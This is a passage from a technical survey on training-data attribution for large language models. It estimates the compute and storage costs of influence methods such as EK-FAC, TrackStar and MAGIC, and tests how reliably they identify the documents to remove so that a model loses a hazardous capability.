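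EK-FAC with streaming is therefore the better choice for one fixed capability. It also suits a handful of capabilities if the developer has all the queries ready before the pass begins, because several averaged gradients fit in memory together. An index is better for comparing many wordings and answer formats, or for keeping a separate score for every prompt. The index is specific to one version of the model, so the developer has to rebuild it after further training.

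A developer can also combine the two methods. An index of a random sample of documents takes little enough compute to use while choosing the prompts. The developer can then use EK-FAC to score the whole corpus once against the final averaged query.

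## What attribution over a trillion-token corpus would cost

To score a whole corpus, a developer has to compute a gradient for every document. The largest search described so far, by Chang and colleagues, covered 160 billion tokens. Large pretraining corpora are now about a hundred times that size, so the compute needed to score one has to be estimated from smaller runs.

### Computation

For each token, a model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter on the forward pass, which gives the loss, and about four on the backward pass, which gives the gradient. Take a model with 7 billion parameters and a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, roughly what Meta used for Llama 3. One pass then needs

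$$6 \times (7\times10^{9}) \times (15\times10^{12}) = 6.3\times10^{23}$$

operations. A data-centre GPU such as Nvidia's H200 might manage $4\times10^{14}$ useful operations per second, about 40% of its theoretical peak. At that speed the pass takes about 440,000 GPU-hours, or 18 days on 1,000 GPUs.

The computation required grows in proportion to the number of parameters and tokens, so a 70-billion-parameter model would need 4.4 million GPU-hours for the same corpus. Training follows the same formula, so scoring every document takes about as much computation as one training epoch, whatever the model's size. Retraining to test the resulting forget set takes nearly as much again, so a developer who does both uses roughly three times the original computation in total.

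Scoring is easier to schedule than training because each document's gradient can be computed independently, so a developer can spread the work over idle GPUs. Fitting the curvature adds little compute, since EK-FAC needs only a sample of documents.

Measured speeds mostly agree with the formula. The last column of this table extends each one to 15 trillion tokens.

| Measurement | Parameters | Tokens per GPU-hour | GPU-hours for 15 trillion tokens |
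|---|---|---|---|
| Formula above | 7 billion | 34 million | 440,000 |
| *LoRIF*, building an index | 7 billion | at most 33 million | at least 450,000 |
| dattri-LLM, EK-FAC | 7 billion | 39 million | 390,000 |
| Bergson, plain gradient products | 7 billion | 18 million | 820,000 |
| *LoRIF*, building an index | 70 billion | at most 5.4 million | at least 2.8 million |
| dattri-LLM, EK-FAC | 72 billion | 3.3 million | 4.5 million |

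The LoRIF figures are given as limits because many of its examples may have been shorter than the maximum length. The dattri-LLM and Bergson figures come from *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which presents a new attribution library and compares it with three others on four H200s. Each test scored only 512 sequences, which took dattri-LLM about six seconds with EK-FAC on the 7-billion-parameter model. A run that lasts weeks will also lose time to slow disks and failed machines.

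On average, dattri-LLM was 3.2 times as fast as its fastest competitor, partly because it chooses for each layer whether to build the full gradient or work with the activations and output gradients that define it. The gap was far larger for EK-FAC on the 7-billion-parameter model, where dattri-LLM processed 83.9 sequences per second and Bergson 0.5. But Bergson was fitting full-sized curvature matrices, while dattri-LLM used compressed ones. The timing also included that fitting, which happens only once and would take up little of a long run, so Bergson's EK-FAC speed is a poor guide to how fast it would process a whole corpus.

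### Why one project's total does not scale

The best-documented compute figure for tracing capabilities comes from Matlin and colleagues at Georgia Tech and the research group EleutherAI. Their whole project used about 37,000 H200-equivalent GPU-hours to attribute 10.5 billion tokens. Scaling that linearly to 15 trillion tokens gives 53 million GPU-hours, over a hundred times the estimate above.

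Much of the total does not depend on the number of tokens attributed. Sorting all 1.26 billion documents in the corpus by topic and format took about 8,000 hours, unlearning experiments took 6,000, and trial runs took 1,500. Only the gradient index, which took 20,000 hours, would grow with the number of tokens.

Even building the index was slow. By the formula, a 7-billion-parameter model should take about 300 GPU-hours to process 10.5 billion tokens, and LoRIF came close to that speed on a model of the same family and size. Part of the difference is probably due to Matlin and colleagues computing their gradients in 32-bit precision, which GPUs handle much more slowly than the 16-bit arithmetic assumed in the formula. A developer should time a few million tokens on the actual set-up before budgeting for a full pass, because an inefficient pipeline can waste more compute than any of the savings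 discussed below can recover.

### Storage

TrackStar's index took 87 terabytes for 365 million passages, or about 240 kilobytes each. At the same average length of 440 tokens per passage, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would contain 34 billion passages, and its index would take about 8 petabytes. The text itself, at roughly four bytes per token, would take about 60 terabytes.

Compression changes this figure a lot. The table applies the size per example from several earlier experiments to the same 34 billion passages.

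| Index | Size per example | 34 billion passages |
|---|---|---|
| LoGra, OLMo-3-7B | 800 KB | 27 PB |
| LoRIF, larger index, OLMo-3-7B | 320 KB | 11 PB |
| TrackStar, 8-billion-parameter model | 240 KB | 8 PB |
| LoRIF, smaller index, OLMo-3-7B | 40 KB | 1.4 PB |
| EOGP, 1 to 32 billion parameters | under 16 KB | under 0.6 PB |

LoRIF's twentyfold saving is relative to LoGra's very large index. LoRIF's smaller index is one-sixth the size of TrackStar's. Splitting the corpus into 1,024-token pieces would more than halve every figure, but each entry would then mix more content.

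Storage grows more slowly with model size than computation does. TrackStar stores the same number of values per passage for any model, although larger models may need more. In *LoRIF*, the smaller index for the 70-billion-parameter model took 94 kilobytes per example. That was 2.4 times as much as for the model a tenth of its size, but the compression settings also differed.

Reading the index takes time too. The single server used in LoRIF's tests read LoGra's index at about 2.2 gigabytes per second. Reading 8 petabytes at that speed would take 42 days, so a developer would need about 100 such servers to answer a batch of queries in ten hours.

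*Training Data Attribution (TDA)* (2025), a feasibility study based on research from 2024, reached similar magnitudes for a larger model. It assumed 100 billion parameters, 100 billion training sequences and about 16,000 stored numbers per sequence, which would take 3.2 petabytes of storage at two bytes per number. It estimated that attribution would need about as much computation as pretraining, and concluded that attribution for frontier models was not implausible, though untested. Speeds measured since then support the computation estimate, but it is still unknown whether the scores stay accurate at that scale.

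### Savings that keep every document

A developer with one fixed, averaged query can stream the corpus without building an index. Quirke and colleagues built this option into Bergson. In this mode, Bergson stores only the scores, which take up about 140 gigabytes for 34 billion passages.

Streaming does not reduce the 440,000 GPU-hours, but extra queries add little computation if they are prepared in advance. Comparing a finished gradient with a query takes about two operations per parameter, while computing the gradient of a 440-token passage takes about 2,600. Ten averaged queries, one for each of ten capabilities or groups of prompts, therefore add less than 1% to the computation.

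Removing duplicates saves much more. Developers often repeat their best documents during training, and of the roughly 3.87 billion documents in the 6-trillion-token mix for OLMo3-7B, only 1.26 billion are distinct. The developer can score each distinct document once, then multiply the score by the number of copies to estimate the effect of deleting them all. This relies on the usual assumption that effects add up.

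The distinct web pages and PDFs in this corpus contain about 2.1 trillion tokens, based on the token shares that Matlin and colleagues report. Under the formula, scoring all of them with a 7-billion-parameter model would take about 62,000 GPU-hours, less than twice what their project used in total. So a well-funded research group could do exhaustive attribution for at least one capable open model, if the group's software runs near the speeds in the first table.

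Truncating documents also reduces the compute needed for the gradient pass, as *LoRIF* notes. The distinct web pages and PDFs average about 1,900 tokens, so a 1,024-token limit would cut much of the text. This is risky for a forget set because the dangerous part of a scientific paper may well be the methods section, which could fall after the cutoff.

### Scoring only a sample

Most studies save computation by scoring a small part of the corpus. Matlin and colleagues scored 5.68 million of the 1.26 billion distinct documents, or 0.45%. Researchers can use a sample of this size to learn which kinds of text matter, but not to produce a forget set.

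A random 0.45% of documents contains, on average, 0.45% of the documents responsible for a capability. If the model learned some hazardous skill from 100,000 documents, the sample would include about 450 of them. Even if a developer correctly identified all 450, removed them and retrained, the other 99,550 would still be in the training data.

A sample designed to cover every kind of document can be even worse for this purpose. Matlin and colleagues divided the corpus into 576 combinations of topic and format and drew up to 10,000 documents from each, so that rare kinds would be measured as reliably as common ones. The largest group, academic writing on science and technology, has 44 million documents, and the sample includes only one in 4,400 of them. For academic writing on health, it includes one in 1,700. These two groups probably contain much of the text that teaches hazardous biology.

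Doubling the size of a random sample doubles both the compute needed to score it and the share of all responsible documents that it contains. To catch 90% of them this way, a developer has to score 90% of the corpus. Building a forget set with less compute requires some way of guessing which documents are worth scoring.

### Searching the text first

The simplest way to guess which documents matter is to search the corpus for terms related to the capability. A developer could then compute gradients only for the best-matching 1%, which would cut the gradient pass from 440,000 GPU-hours to about 4,400.

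Experiments by Chang and colleagues suggest that such a search misses useful passages. Across all of C4, the passages that TrackStar ranked highest had a tail-patch score of 2.11%, compared with 0.83% for keyword search. Only 62% of TrackStar's top passages contained even a partial match to the answer. Some of the rest were noise, but a search for the answer's name would have excluded the useful ones too.

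These queries were about single facts, and a search for a whole subject can use a broader keyword filter. But a document that the filter rejects still never gets a score, so the influence ranking can only narrow down the documents that matched the keywords.

A developer can estimate how much of the total influence lies outside the filter by scoring a random 0.1% of the rejected documents, which takes about 440 GPU-hours. If that share is large, the filter is too narrow.

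### Scoring with a smaller model

Attribution takes less computation on a model with fewer parameters, so a developer might trace the capability in a small proxy model trained on the same corpus. The saving is smaller than the drop in parameters suggests. In tests by Liu and colleagues, EK-FAC ran only four times as fast on a model with 0.5 billion parameters as on one with 7.6 billion. At the smaller model's speed, 15 trillion tokens would still take about 97,000 GPU-hours.

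The harder question is whether the proxy's scores apply to the large model. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models of several sizes on ten datasets and measured their losses on six test sets. Datasets that gave a low loss in small models generally did so in the 760-million-parameter reference model too. This held for proxies trained with 175 times less compute than the reference model. At 370 times less, the agreement weakened on SQuAD and TriviaQA, question-answering benchmarks that are closer to factual recall than the other tests.

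On two benchmarks, the small proxy models did no better than guessing, yet their losses still rose and fell with those of the large model. A developer may therefore be able to learn something about a skill by studying a model that is too small to have that skill.

But these results compare whole datasets, whereas a forget set depends on individual documents. Khaddaj and colleagues tested attribution itself only on image classifiers. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, TRAK scores from proxies up to 1,000 times smaller predicted the large model's behaviour almost as well as scores from the large model itself, with an LDS of 0.19 against 0.21. Both values are low, so the result mostly shows that scores from small models are about as weak at prediction as scores from the large one.

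For language models, they tested data selection instead, using the DSDM method. The benefit held until the proxy's training compute fell to about a quarter of the reference model's, a far smaller reduction than the dataset comparison suggested. Ruis and colleagues found a near-zero correlation between their two models' document scores. This is more direct evidence about ranking documents in large language models, so a forget set should not be chosen by a proxy's ranking alone.

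### Predicting the scores from the text

A developer can also train a small text model to predict a document's influence score from its text. The developer computes real influence scores for a few million documents, trains the model on them, and runs it over the rest of the corpus. Unlike a keyword search, the model can pick up patterns associated with high influence that nobody thought to search for.

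This takes little computation because the small model needs only a forward pass. At the speed assumed earlier, a 100-million-parameter model would process 15 trillion tokens in about 2,100 GPU-hours. Real pipelines are slower. Matlin and colleagues used 8,000 H200-equivalent GPU-hours to run topic and format classifiers of roughly this size over 1.26 billion documents.

The predictions are too rough to use directly as a forget set. Suppose again that 100,000 of the 1.26 billion documents are responsible for a skill, and that the predictor finds 80% of them while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of the others. Its list will contain 80,000 responsible documents and about 1.26 million irrelevant ones.

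The developer can then compute real gradients for the flagged documents. At 1,900 tokens each, they total 2.6 billion tokens, which take about 75 GPU-hours by the formula, or about 4,900 at the speed of Matlin and colleagues' index. To the extent that the influence scores are right, this second step removes many of the false alarms, but it can't recover the 20% that the predictor missed. Those are probably unusual documents, since a predictor best learns the patterns that occur often in its training sample.

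A developer should therefore hold back part of the scored sample and check how many of its highest-scoring documents the predictor finds. A predictor can achieve a good average correlation by ordering millions of unimportant documents correctly and still miss the few at the top. The 450 responsible documents in a 0.45% sample may also be too few for the predictor to learn from. Scoring more documents from the groups that look promising would help.

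### Who has the corpus and the checkpoints

All of these methods need the training documents, not just downloadable weights, and most developers don't publish those documents. Matlin and colleagues name three groups of models with an open corpus, open checkpoints and an open tokenizer: OLMo, Pythia, and the models trained on the Common Pile, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text. They chose OLMo3 because it has the most thorough evaluation procedure of the three.

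EK-FAC and TrackStar can work from the final checkpoint alone. Methods that follow the course of training also need intermediate checkpoints, and Quirke and colleagues note that the Llama and Qwen families come with only the final one. Outsiders can apply those methods to such models only when they do the fine-tuning themselves.

The developer of a closed model has the corpus, the checkpoints and enough GPUs for a full pass. Outside researchers have none of these for that model, so they cannot compute its forget set or check one the developer has computed.

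## How well the scores predict retraining

A developer who deletes documents because of their influence scores is relying on those scores to predict the effect of retraining without them. Quirke and colleagues tested how well four methods make such predictions for GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They scored the training examples for their influence on 50 test passages, retrained the model 400 times on random subsets of the data, and compared the predicted results with the actual ones.

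| Method | LDS | Pearson correlation | Pairs of subsets in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.98 | 0.98 | 93% |
| SOURCE | 0.39 | 0.43 | 64% |
| EK-FAC | 0.26 | 0.30 | 60% |
| TrackStar | 0.18 | 0.21 | 57% |

The last column converts the Pearson correlation into the chance of correctly predicting which of two random subsets gives the lower loss, assuming normal distributions. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The values depend on the set-up. For example, EK-FAC reached an LDS of 0.39 in *LoRIF*'s GPT-2 tests. TrackStar probably scores lower partly because it compresses the gradients.

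A ranking with a low LDS can still be useful, but it is limited. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) shows that if documents' effects are additive, the correlation across random subsets equals the correlation between the predicted and true effects of individual documents. If predicted and true effects are both normally distributed and a developer removes the 1% of documents with the highest predicted effects, a perfect ranking would remove documents whose true effects average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.26, the average would be 0.7. That is still better than removing documents at random, but the developer would miss most of the documents that matter most.

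### How MAGIC differentiates through training

EK-FAC and TrackStar work from the finished model. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, instead follow each document's effect through the training run itself. They give every document a weight and calculate how the final query loss would respond to a small change in that weight:

1. Train the model with a fixed seed and document order, saving enough intermediate states to reconstruct the run.
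2. Compute the query gradient at the end of training.
3. Go back one training step. For each document in that step's batch, multiply its gradient by the query gradient to get its contribution.
4. Convert the query gradient into the sensitivity of the final loss to the parameters before that step.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 back to the start, and add up each document's contributions.

For plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ and batch size $B$, the calculation is

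$$v_T = \nabla L(q), \qquad v_t = (I - \eta H_t)\,v_{t+1}, \qquad I(m,q) = \sum_{t:\,m \in \text{batch } t} \tfrac{\eta}{B}\,\nabla L_t(m)^{\top} v_{t+1}$$

where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the batch loss at step $t$ and $\nabla L_t(m)$ is the document's gradient at that step. MAGIC handles more complex optimisers by also differentiating through the running averages they keep.

Each later training step multiplies a document's effect by $I - \eta H_t$. With a learning rate of 0.1, this factor is 0.8 along a direction with curvature 2, so about 11% of the effect remains after ten steps. Along a direction with curvature 0.01, about 37% remains after 1,000 steps. Where the curvature is negative, the effect grows. A score computed from the final checkpoint does not account for these changes.

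*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) introduced SOURCE, a compromise that divides training into a few segments and treats the curvature and gradients as constant within each. SOURCE therefore needs a few saved checkpoints instead of the whole run.

MAGIC uses more compute than training does. The original version keeps a small number of states and recomputes the rest, which takes about $T + T\log T$ training steps for a run of $T$ steps. Quirke and colleagues reduced this to a fixed multiple of $T$ by storing more checkpoints. Each query needs its own backward run, which makes it very hard to trace hundreds of prompts separately. But Chen and colleagues point out that a single run can measure any weighted sum of queries, because differentiation is linear. A capability score that averages many prompts therefore takes only one backward run.

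### Why MAGIC does so well on short runs

Part of MAGIC's accuracy comes from exact calculation. It doesn't approximate the Hessian or assume that training reached a minimum. The rest comes from the question that Ilyas and Engstrom chose to ask. They divide the error of any prediction $\hat f$ of a model output $f$ into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(f)$$

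The error in predicting a retrained model's behavior has two parts, the error in predicting the average over training runs and the random variation between runs. A better attribution method can reduce only the first. Ilyas and Engstrom remove the second by keeping the same starting parameters and document order in every retraining, so that only the data changes. Their method, MAGIC, then predicts how this particular run would have gone without certain documents.

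In that setting, each test removed a random 1% of the training data and retrained the model. MAGIC's LDS was 0.96 for an image classifier, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model trained on instruction data, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. These comparisons somewhat favour MAGIC, because methods such as EK-FAC use only the finished model, not the course of the training run whose details they have to predict.

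The method also needs a smooth training procedure, in which a small change to a document's weight changes the final model predictably. Standard procedures often aren't smooth, but developers can usually modify them to be. Predictions are also more accurate when less data is removed, because they are linear extrapolations from the original dataset.

### Tracing a skill learned from scratch

Pretraining is much longer than these fine-tuning runs. Lee and colleagues tested MAGIC on a skill that small models learned during pretraining. They trained models with 86 million and 152 million parameters on a mixture of web text and synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic came from four families of data, with equal numbers of tokens:

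- worked examples, which show each step in the same format as the test;
- primitive facts, such as 88 × 2 = 176, with no chain of steps;
- verbal procedures, which describe the steps in sentences;
- code traces, which write the steps as assignments to a variable.

The test consisted of 200 problems that required an addition followed by a multiplication. The training data included several other two-step combinations but never this one. Models trained without arithmetic solved none of the problems. The 152-million-parameter model solved all 200 after a third of its training, and an 86-million-parameter model solved 189.

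MAGIC failed on a full run of the smaller model. The backward gradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step, and over 30,518 steps it exceeded the largest number the computer could store, so 44.7% of the scores for individual 512-token blocks weren't finite. Lee and colleagues then limited the size of the backward gradient, which gave finite scores but an LDS of only 0.22 and 0.17 for two seeds. Each figure comes from just 12 retrained models, so neither differs reliably from zero, but the test could also have missed a moderate correlation. Stronger damping in the optimiser didn't help because the model then failed to learn arithmetic.

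The scores predicted retraining far better over short windows. Lee and colleagues continued training the larger model from four checkpoints, for 100 steps each on new blocks, and traced only those steps. They retrained each window 48 times, leaving out a different random 1% of the blocks each time, and measured the LDS on eight held-out problems.

| Stage of learning | Problems solved at the start (of 200) | Median LDS | Range across problems |
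|---|---|---|---|
| Before the skill | 0 | 0.99 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Skill appearing | 17 | 0.86 | 0.78–0.96 |
| Skill forming | 89 | 0.99 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Skill present | 174 | 0.99 | 0.99–0.99 |

With 256 blocks per step, the smaller model's LDS fell as windows grew longer, from 0.57–0.94 at 100 steps to 0.28 at 200 and −0.08 at 400. The LDS was also lower with smaller batches, but these required more steps, so the experiment can't separate the effect of batch size from that of step count. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) identifies the learning rate and the length of the run as the main influences on one important type of error in trajectory-based methods.

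For comparison, Lee and colleagues scored the blocks with a plain product of gradients at each window's starting checkpoint. The LDS of these scores was between −0.08 and 0.21, compared with 0.57 to 0.99 for MAGIC on the same retrained models, even though they ranked arithmetic as helpful and web text as harmful, which seems plausible. Relevant-looking documents at the top of a ranking are therefore not enough reason for a developer to accept it. TrackStar and SOURCE exceeded the project's compute limits, so the experiment doesn't show how well they predict retraining.

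The short windows also predicted a gradual fall in loss, while most of the improvement in accuracy came later. Within a window, the number of problems solved rose by at most seven.

### Families that mattered across runs

MAGIC's block rankings were accurate only for the run they came from. Lee and colleagues trained on identical blocks with different batch sizes, optimisers or damping, and the rankings from these runs had correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. Rankings from different seeds agreed just as poorly, and their top 5% overlapped about as much as expected by chance.

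The influence of whole families was more consistent. Lee and colleagues divided each family's share of the most helpful 5% of blocks, and its share of the most harmful 5%, by its share of the data. Chance would give a value of 1. They also deleted each family and continued training from the checkpoint where the skill first appeared, with three seeds per family. The table shows both results.

| Family | Helpful 5% | Harmful 5% | Problems solved after deletion |
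|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 2.64 | 2.43 | 0 |
| Primitive facts | 2.14 | 2.16 | 126 |
| Code traces | 1.39 | 1.41 | 139 |
| Verbal procedures | 1.21 | 1.23 | 144 |
| Web text | 0.16 | 0.19 | 163 |
| Random blocks | – | – | 148 |

Worked examples and primitive facts were common at both ends of the ranking in most configurations. Worked examples were less common at the helpful end in fully trained smaller models, which had already seen all the arithmetic blocks. Individual blocks from these two families could move the loss strongly in either direction, so their high share of the helpful end doesn't mean the average block helped. Still, ranking the four arithmetic families by their share of the helpful end gave the same order as ranking them by how much deleting them hurt the model. With four families, the chance of a coincidental match is 1 in 24.

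Deleting worked examples stopped the models from improving on the test, but it may have removed the answer format more than the arithmetic. The trained models solved up to 99% of problems written in familiar formats but at most 2% of the same problems in ordinary English. Deleting primitive facts gives better evidence of an effect on arithmetic itself, because these facts don't share the test's format and the models still solved 22 fewer problems without them. The gain from deleting web text is harder to interpret, because the deletion also raised the share of arithmetic in the remaining data.

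### One run or an average over runs

Scores specific to one training run suit a developer who plans to alter the finished model from that run through unlearning. Developers who plan to retrain usually want a forget set that works on average over seeds. Reusing the original seed would only partly remove this need, because training soon diverges from the original run when a large amount of data is removed.

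Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that leave-one-out is "not broken, just noisy", and that sceptics have drawn the wrong conclusion from failures to predict individual retrainings. Deleting one document from a large corpus changes the distribution of possible models only slightly, and a few retrained models can't reveal such a small shift. An influence method can therefore estimate the distribution well and still correlate poorly with one retraining. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) applies a related distributional method to large language models.

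Mlodozeniec and colleagues also prove that differentiation through training approaches the influence function as training continues, except for a component in directions where the loss is completely flat. The proof assumes, among other things, that learning steps shrink steadily and that training converges to a minimum. On a small regression task, the two methods' predictions reached a correlation of about 90% late in training. These results are a good reason to use influence functions on well-converged models, but a language model that reads most of its corpus once may not be close to meeting the proof's conditions.

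The distributional view doesn't remove the practical problem of finding the right documents. The natural remedy is to average the scores from several runs. If the scores from any two runs have a correlation of $c$, the average over $R$ runs has a correlation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{Rc}{1+(R-1)c}}$$

with the average over infinitely many runs. At $c = 0.05$, within the range that Lee and colleagues found for blocks, a single run gives 0.22 and ten runs give 0.59. Reaching 0.9 takes about 80 runs. Their figures come from small models and short windows, so agreement may be better elsewhere, but no developer can pretrain a large model 80 times to find out which documents to delete.

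An average can also hide differences between individual runs. In one regression example, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one training point changed the average prediction modestly but made retrained models vary much more. A forget set with a similar effect might remove a dangerous skill in some runs and leave it nearly intact in others, which testing a single retrained model could easily miss.

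### Facts repeated in many documents

Recall tests can show whether a method finds every document that teaches something, if nothing else could have taught it. In one such test, from *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so the fine-tuning documents were the only possible source. They varied the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50, with different wording in each. For a fact with $N$ documents, they measured how many of them ranked in the top $N$.

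In one task, the model learned that certain made-up functions always return a fixed value. As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for TRAK, and from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC. The other gradient methods stayed below 0.35 throughout. TRAK's recall also fell to nearly zero when documents were added that imitated the wording of the questions but contained no relevant facts. In a harder task about rules for sorting objects, no gradient method exceeded 0.32. Keyword search did well on both tasks because the documents contained distinctive words.

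As with near-duplicates, when 50 documents teach a model the same thing, a low score for one of them can correctly estimate the effect of removing it alone, but a forget set still has to include all 50.

The researchers traced much of the problem to how methods calculate and combine gradients. The ordinary loss gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident in a token, but the log-odds gradient, which TRAK starts from, does not. Under the ordinary loss, the words that taught the model the fact can therefore contribute very little by the end of training, because the model has learned to predict them. Averaging over the whole document then mixes this weak signal with noise from irrelevant words.

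Using the log-odds gradient and keeping only the highest-scoring tokens restored much of the lost recall. In one test with 50 documents per fact, a plain gradient product had a recall of 0.01. Keeping only the top ten tokens raised it to 0.30, switching to log-odds alone raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. Across six methods, the combination improved average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points. The log-odds loss also improved results in a removal experiment on real facts.

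This conflicts with Chang and colleagues' finding that extra weight on confidently predicted tokens ruined TRAK's rankings. The data may explain the difference, since a confidently predicted token is often the answer in a fine-tuning set about a few invented facts, but more often a word such as "of" in millions of ordinary sentences. A developer should test the log-odds loss on a large, realistic pool before using it for pretraining data. A score built from a few tokens also no longer estimates the effect of deleting the document, although it can still help find candidates.

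### What the sceptical studies found

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) reported an early negative result for influence functions in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* They fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter chat models with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, and tested whether attribution methods could find the relevant training examples. When harmful examples made up about 8% of Llama-2's fine-tuning data, the best influence method ranked a harmful example first for 7% of harmful test prompts. Ranking by similarity of the model's internal representations did so for 98%.

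Li and colleagues suggest three causes: errors in approximating the Hessian, uncertain convergence, and a weak link between changes in parameters and changes in behaviour. The first two remain serious concerns. As evidence for the third, they show that harmless and harmful fine-tuning moved the parameters equally far but had very different effects on safety. But an influence score multiplies the parameter shift by the query gradient, so it depends on the shift's direction as well as its size. Equal distances therefore don't show that the score is unrelated to behaviour.

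The study didn't test EK-FAC, and it mostly judged methods by whether they found examples with the expected label. Its results favored representation similarity, but that method did poorly in all of Yu and colleagues' experiments.

Sindlinger and colleagues obtained more mixed results for pretraining. They used queries that their models answered correctly only when the relevant sentences were in the training data. At best, 30% to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the relevant grammatical pattern, depending on the pattern. For facts, the best figures were 35% on one corpus and 26% on another. K-FAC was the most reliable on grammar, TrackStar did best on facts, and gradient similarity without a curvature correction did worst overall. Many of the remaining sentences were indirectly relevant, so these percentages understate how often the methods found something useful. But the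 experiment used one seed and a sample of the corpus, and it provides no evidence that the documents' exact order is reliable.

### Agreement between methods is not a substitute

Comparing two methods takes less computation than retraining, but it measures only whether they agree, not how well either predicts retraining. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models and five tasks. The methods used gradients, internal representations, text embeddings or shared words. Rankings from different types of method agreed little, and the correlation between gradient and embedding methods was negligible.

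Even gradient methods with and without a Hessian had almost no rank correlation on average, yet the scores from one could often predict which of two documents the other would rank higher. This is probably because the prediction test fits a separate weight for each query and can therefore reverse the order. Two methods that agree on some queries and give the opposite order on others could have almost no average correlation and still predict each other's rankings. A developer who combines methods should check the direction of the scores before averaging them.

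Two methods that agree may share the same mistake, because most gradient methods use the same final checkpoint and some also use similar curvature approximations. Disagreement is more informative, because it shows that at least one of the rankings predicts retraining poorly.

### Errors that averaging over prompts leaves behind

Averaging over prompts reduces errors that differ from one prompt to the next, such as matches to a name or an unusual phrase. It can't remove errors that affect every prompt in the same way. To see how much this matters, suppose each predicted effect equals the true effect plus an unrelated error, with the same variances for every prompt. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between predicted and true effects for one prompt, $r$ the correlation between the true effects on two prompts, and $s$ the correlation between their errors. For an average over $n$ prompts, the correlation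 becomes

$$\rho_n = \left[1 + \left(\frac{1}{\rho^2}-1\right)\frac{s+(1-s)/n}{r+(1-r)/n}\right]^{-1/2}$$

Starting from $\rho = 0.26$, with 100 prompts and $r = 0.3$, the result depends heavily on how similar the errors are.

| Correlation between errors | Correlation for the averaged score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 0.41 |
| 0.3 | 0.26 |
| 0.6 | 0.19 |

Averaging scores helps only if their errors are less similar across prompts than the true effects are. When the prompts cover separate facts, the true effects have little in common, so even a small shared error can make the averaged score worse than the individual ones.

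Three sources of error are likely to be shared:

- **Curvature bias.** Every prompt uses the same approximate Hessian. If it exaggerates a direction that all the prompts involve, the average keeps that error. A more accurate inverse can reduce it.
- **Seed dependence.** Every prompt uses the same trained model. In one window of Lee and colleagues' experiment, rankings for eight problems had correlations of 0.08 to 0.42 with each other, mostly higher than the agreement between runs. Adding prompts therefore gives a more precise ranking for that run, while only additional runs show which documents matter in general.
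- **Faded signals.** Every prompt uses the same document gradient. If the model has already learned a document well, that gradient may be small for all of them. Between the first and last of Lee and colleagues' windows, the typical effect of removing 1% of the blocks fell by a factor of 44, and worked examples' share of the most helpful blocks fell from 2.8 times chance to 1.4. Earlier checkpoints can recover some of this information.

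### Testing a capability score

The most direct test for a forget set would measure the LDS on the capability's mean loss. The experiments above come close to this test but don't run it. Lee and colleagues traced loss on held-out arithmetic but calculated the LDS separately for each problem. Quirke and colleagues used an averaged query for hazardous biology but compared only one targeted removal with a random one.

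A developer can run the missing test on small models trained on a sample of the same corpus:

1. Compute capability scores with the method and the kind of query intended for the large model.
2. Retrain on at least 50 random subsets, and record the mean loss on prompts that weren't in the query.
3. Calculate the correlation between this loss and the prediction from the summed scores.
4. Repeat some of the retrainings with other seeds to estimate how much of the variation is noise.
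5. Compare the rankings from two or more full runs, both for individual documents and for groups.

For methods that follow training, the developer can also check predictions by retraining the large model itself over short windows. Fifty retrainings of 100 steps each take 5,000 steps, or 0.5% of a run with a million steps of the same size. This tests the predictions only for documents in the window and over those 100 steps. It is also a poor test for EK-FAC, which estimates a document's effect after training has settled, so the developer has to test EK-FAC on the small models.

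## Scoring kinds of documents instead of single documents

In Lee and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, the influence of whole families of data was more consistent across training runs than the rankings of individual blocks. A developer can therefore average influence over documents of one kind as well as over the prompts, which gives a score for that kind of text, such as academic writing on health.

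### The second average

For a kind $K$ with $|K|$ documents, the score is the mean of the documents' capability scores:

$$\bar I(K) = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{m\in K}\bar I(m) = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{m\in K}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(m,q_i)$$

Influence is also linear in the document gradient, so a developer can combine the gradients of all documents of one kind before comparing them with the query. For this reason, *TiKMiX* (2025), a method for adjusting the mixture of pretraining data, accumulates gradients over an entire data domain.

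The main benefit of scoring kinds of documents is less noise. If the errors in single documents' scores are independent and have standard deviation $s$, the mean score of 10,000 documents has a standard error of $0.01s$. But documents of one kind often share a template or style, which gives them similar errors. If the errors of any two documents have a correlation of 0.01, the standard error is $0.10s$, and adding more documents hardly lowers it.

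A developer who scores kinds of documents loses the list of individual documents. Every document of a kind gets the same score, whether it helps the model learn the skill or merely resembles documents that do.

Removing a whole kind of document also strains the assumption that the effects of removing individual documents add up. Early evidence was encouraging. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) tested 1,700 subsets per dataset, from 0.25% to 25% of the training points, and found that predicted and actual effects ranked them similarly. It also notes that clusters of similar points, such as near-duplicates, can be an exception.

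### A map of social and scientific reasoning

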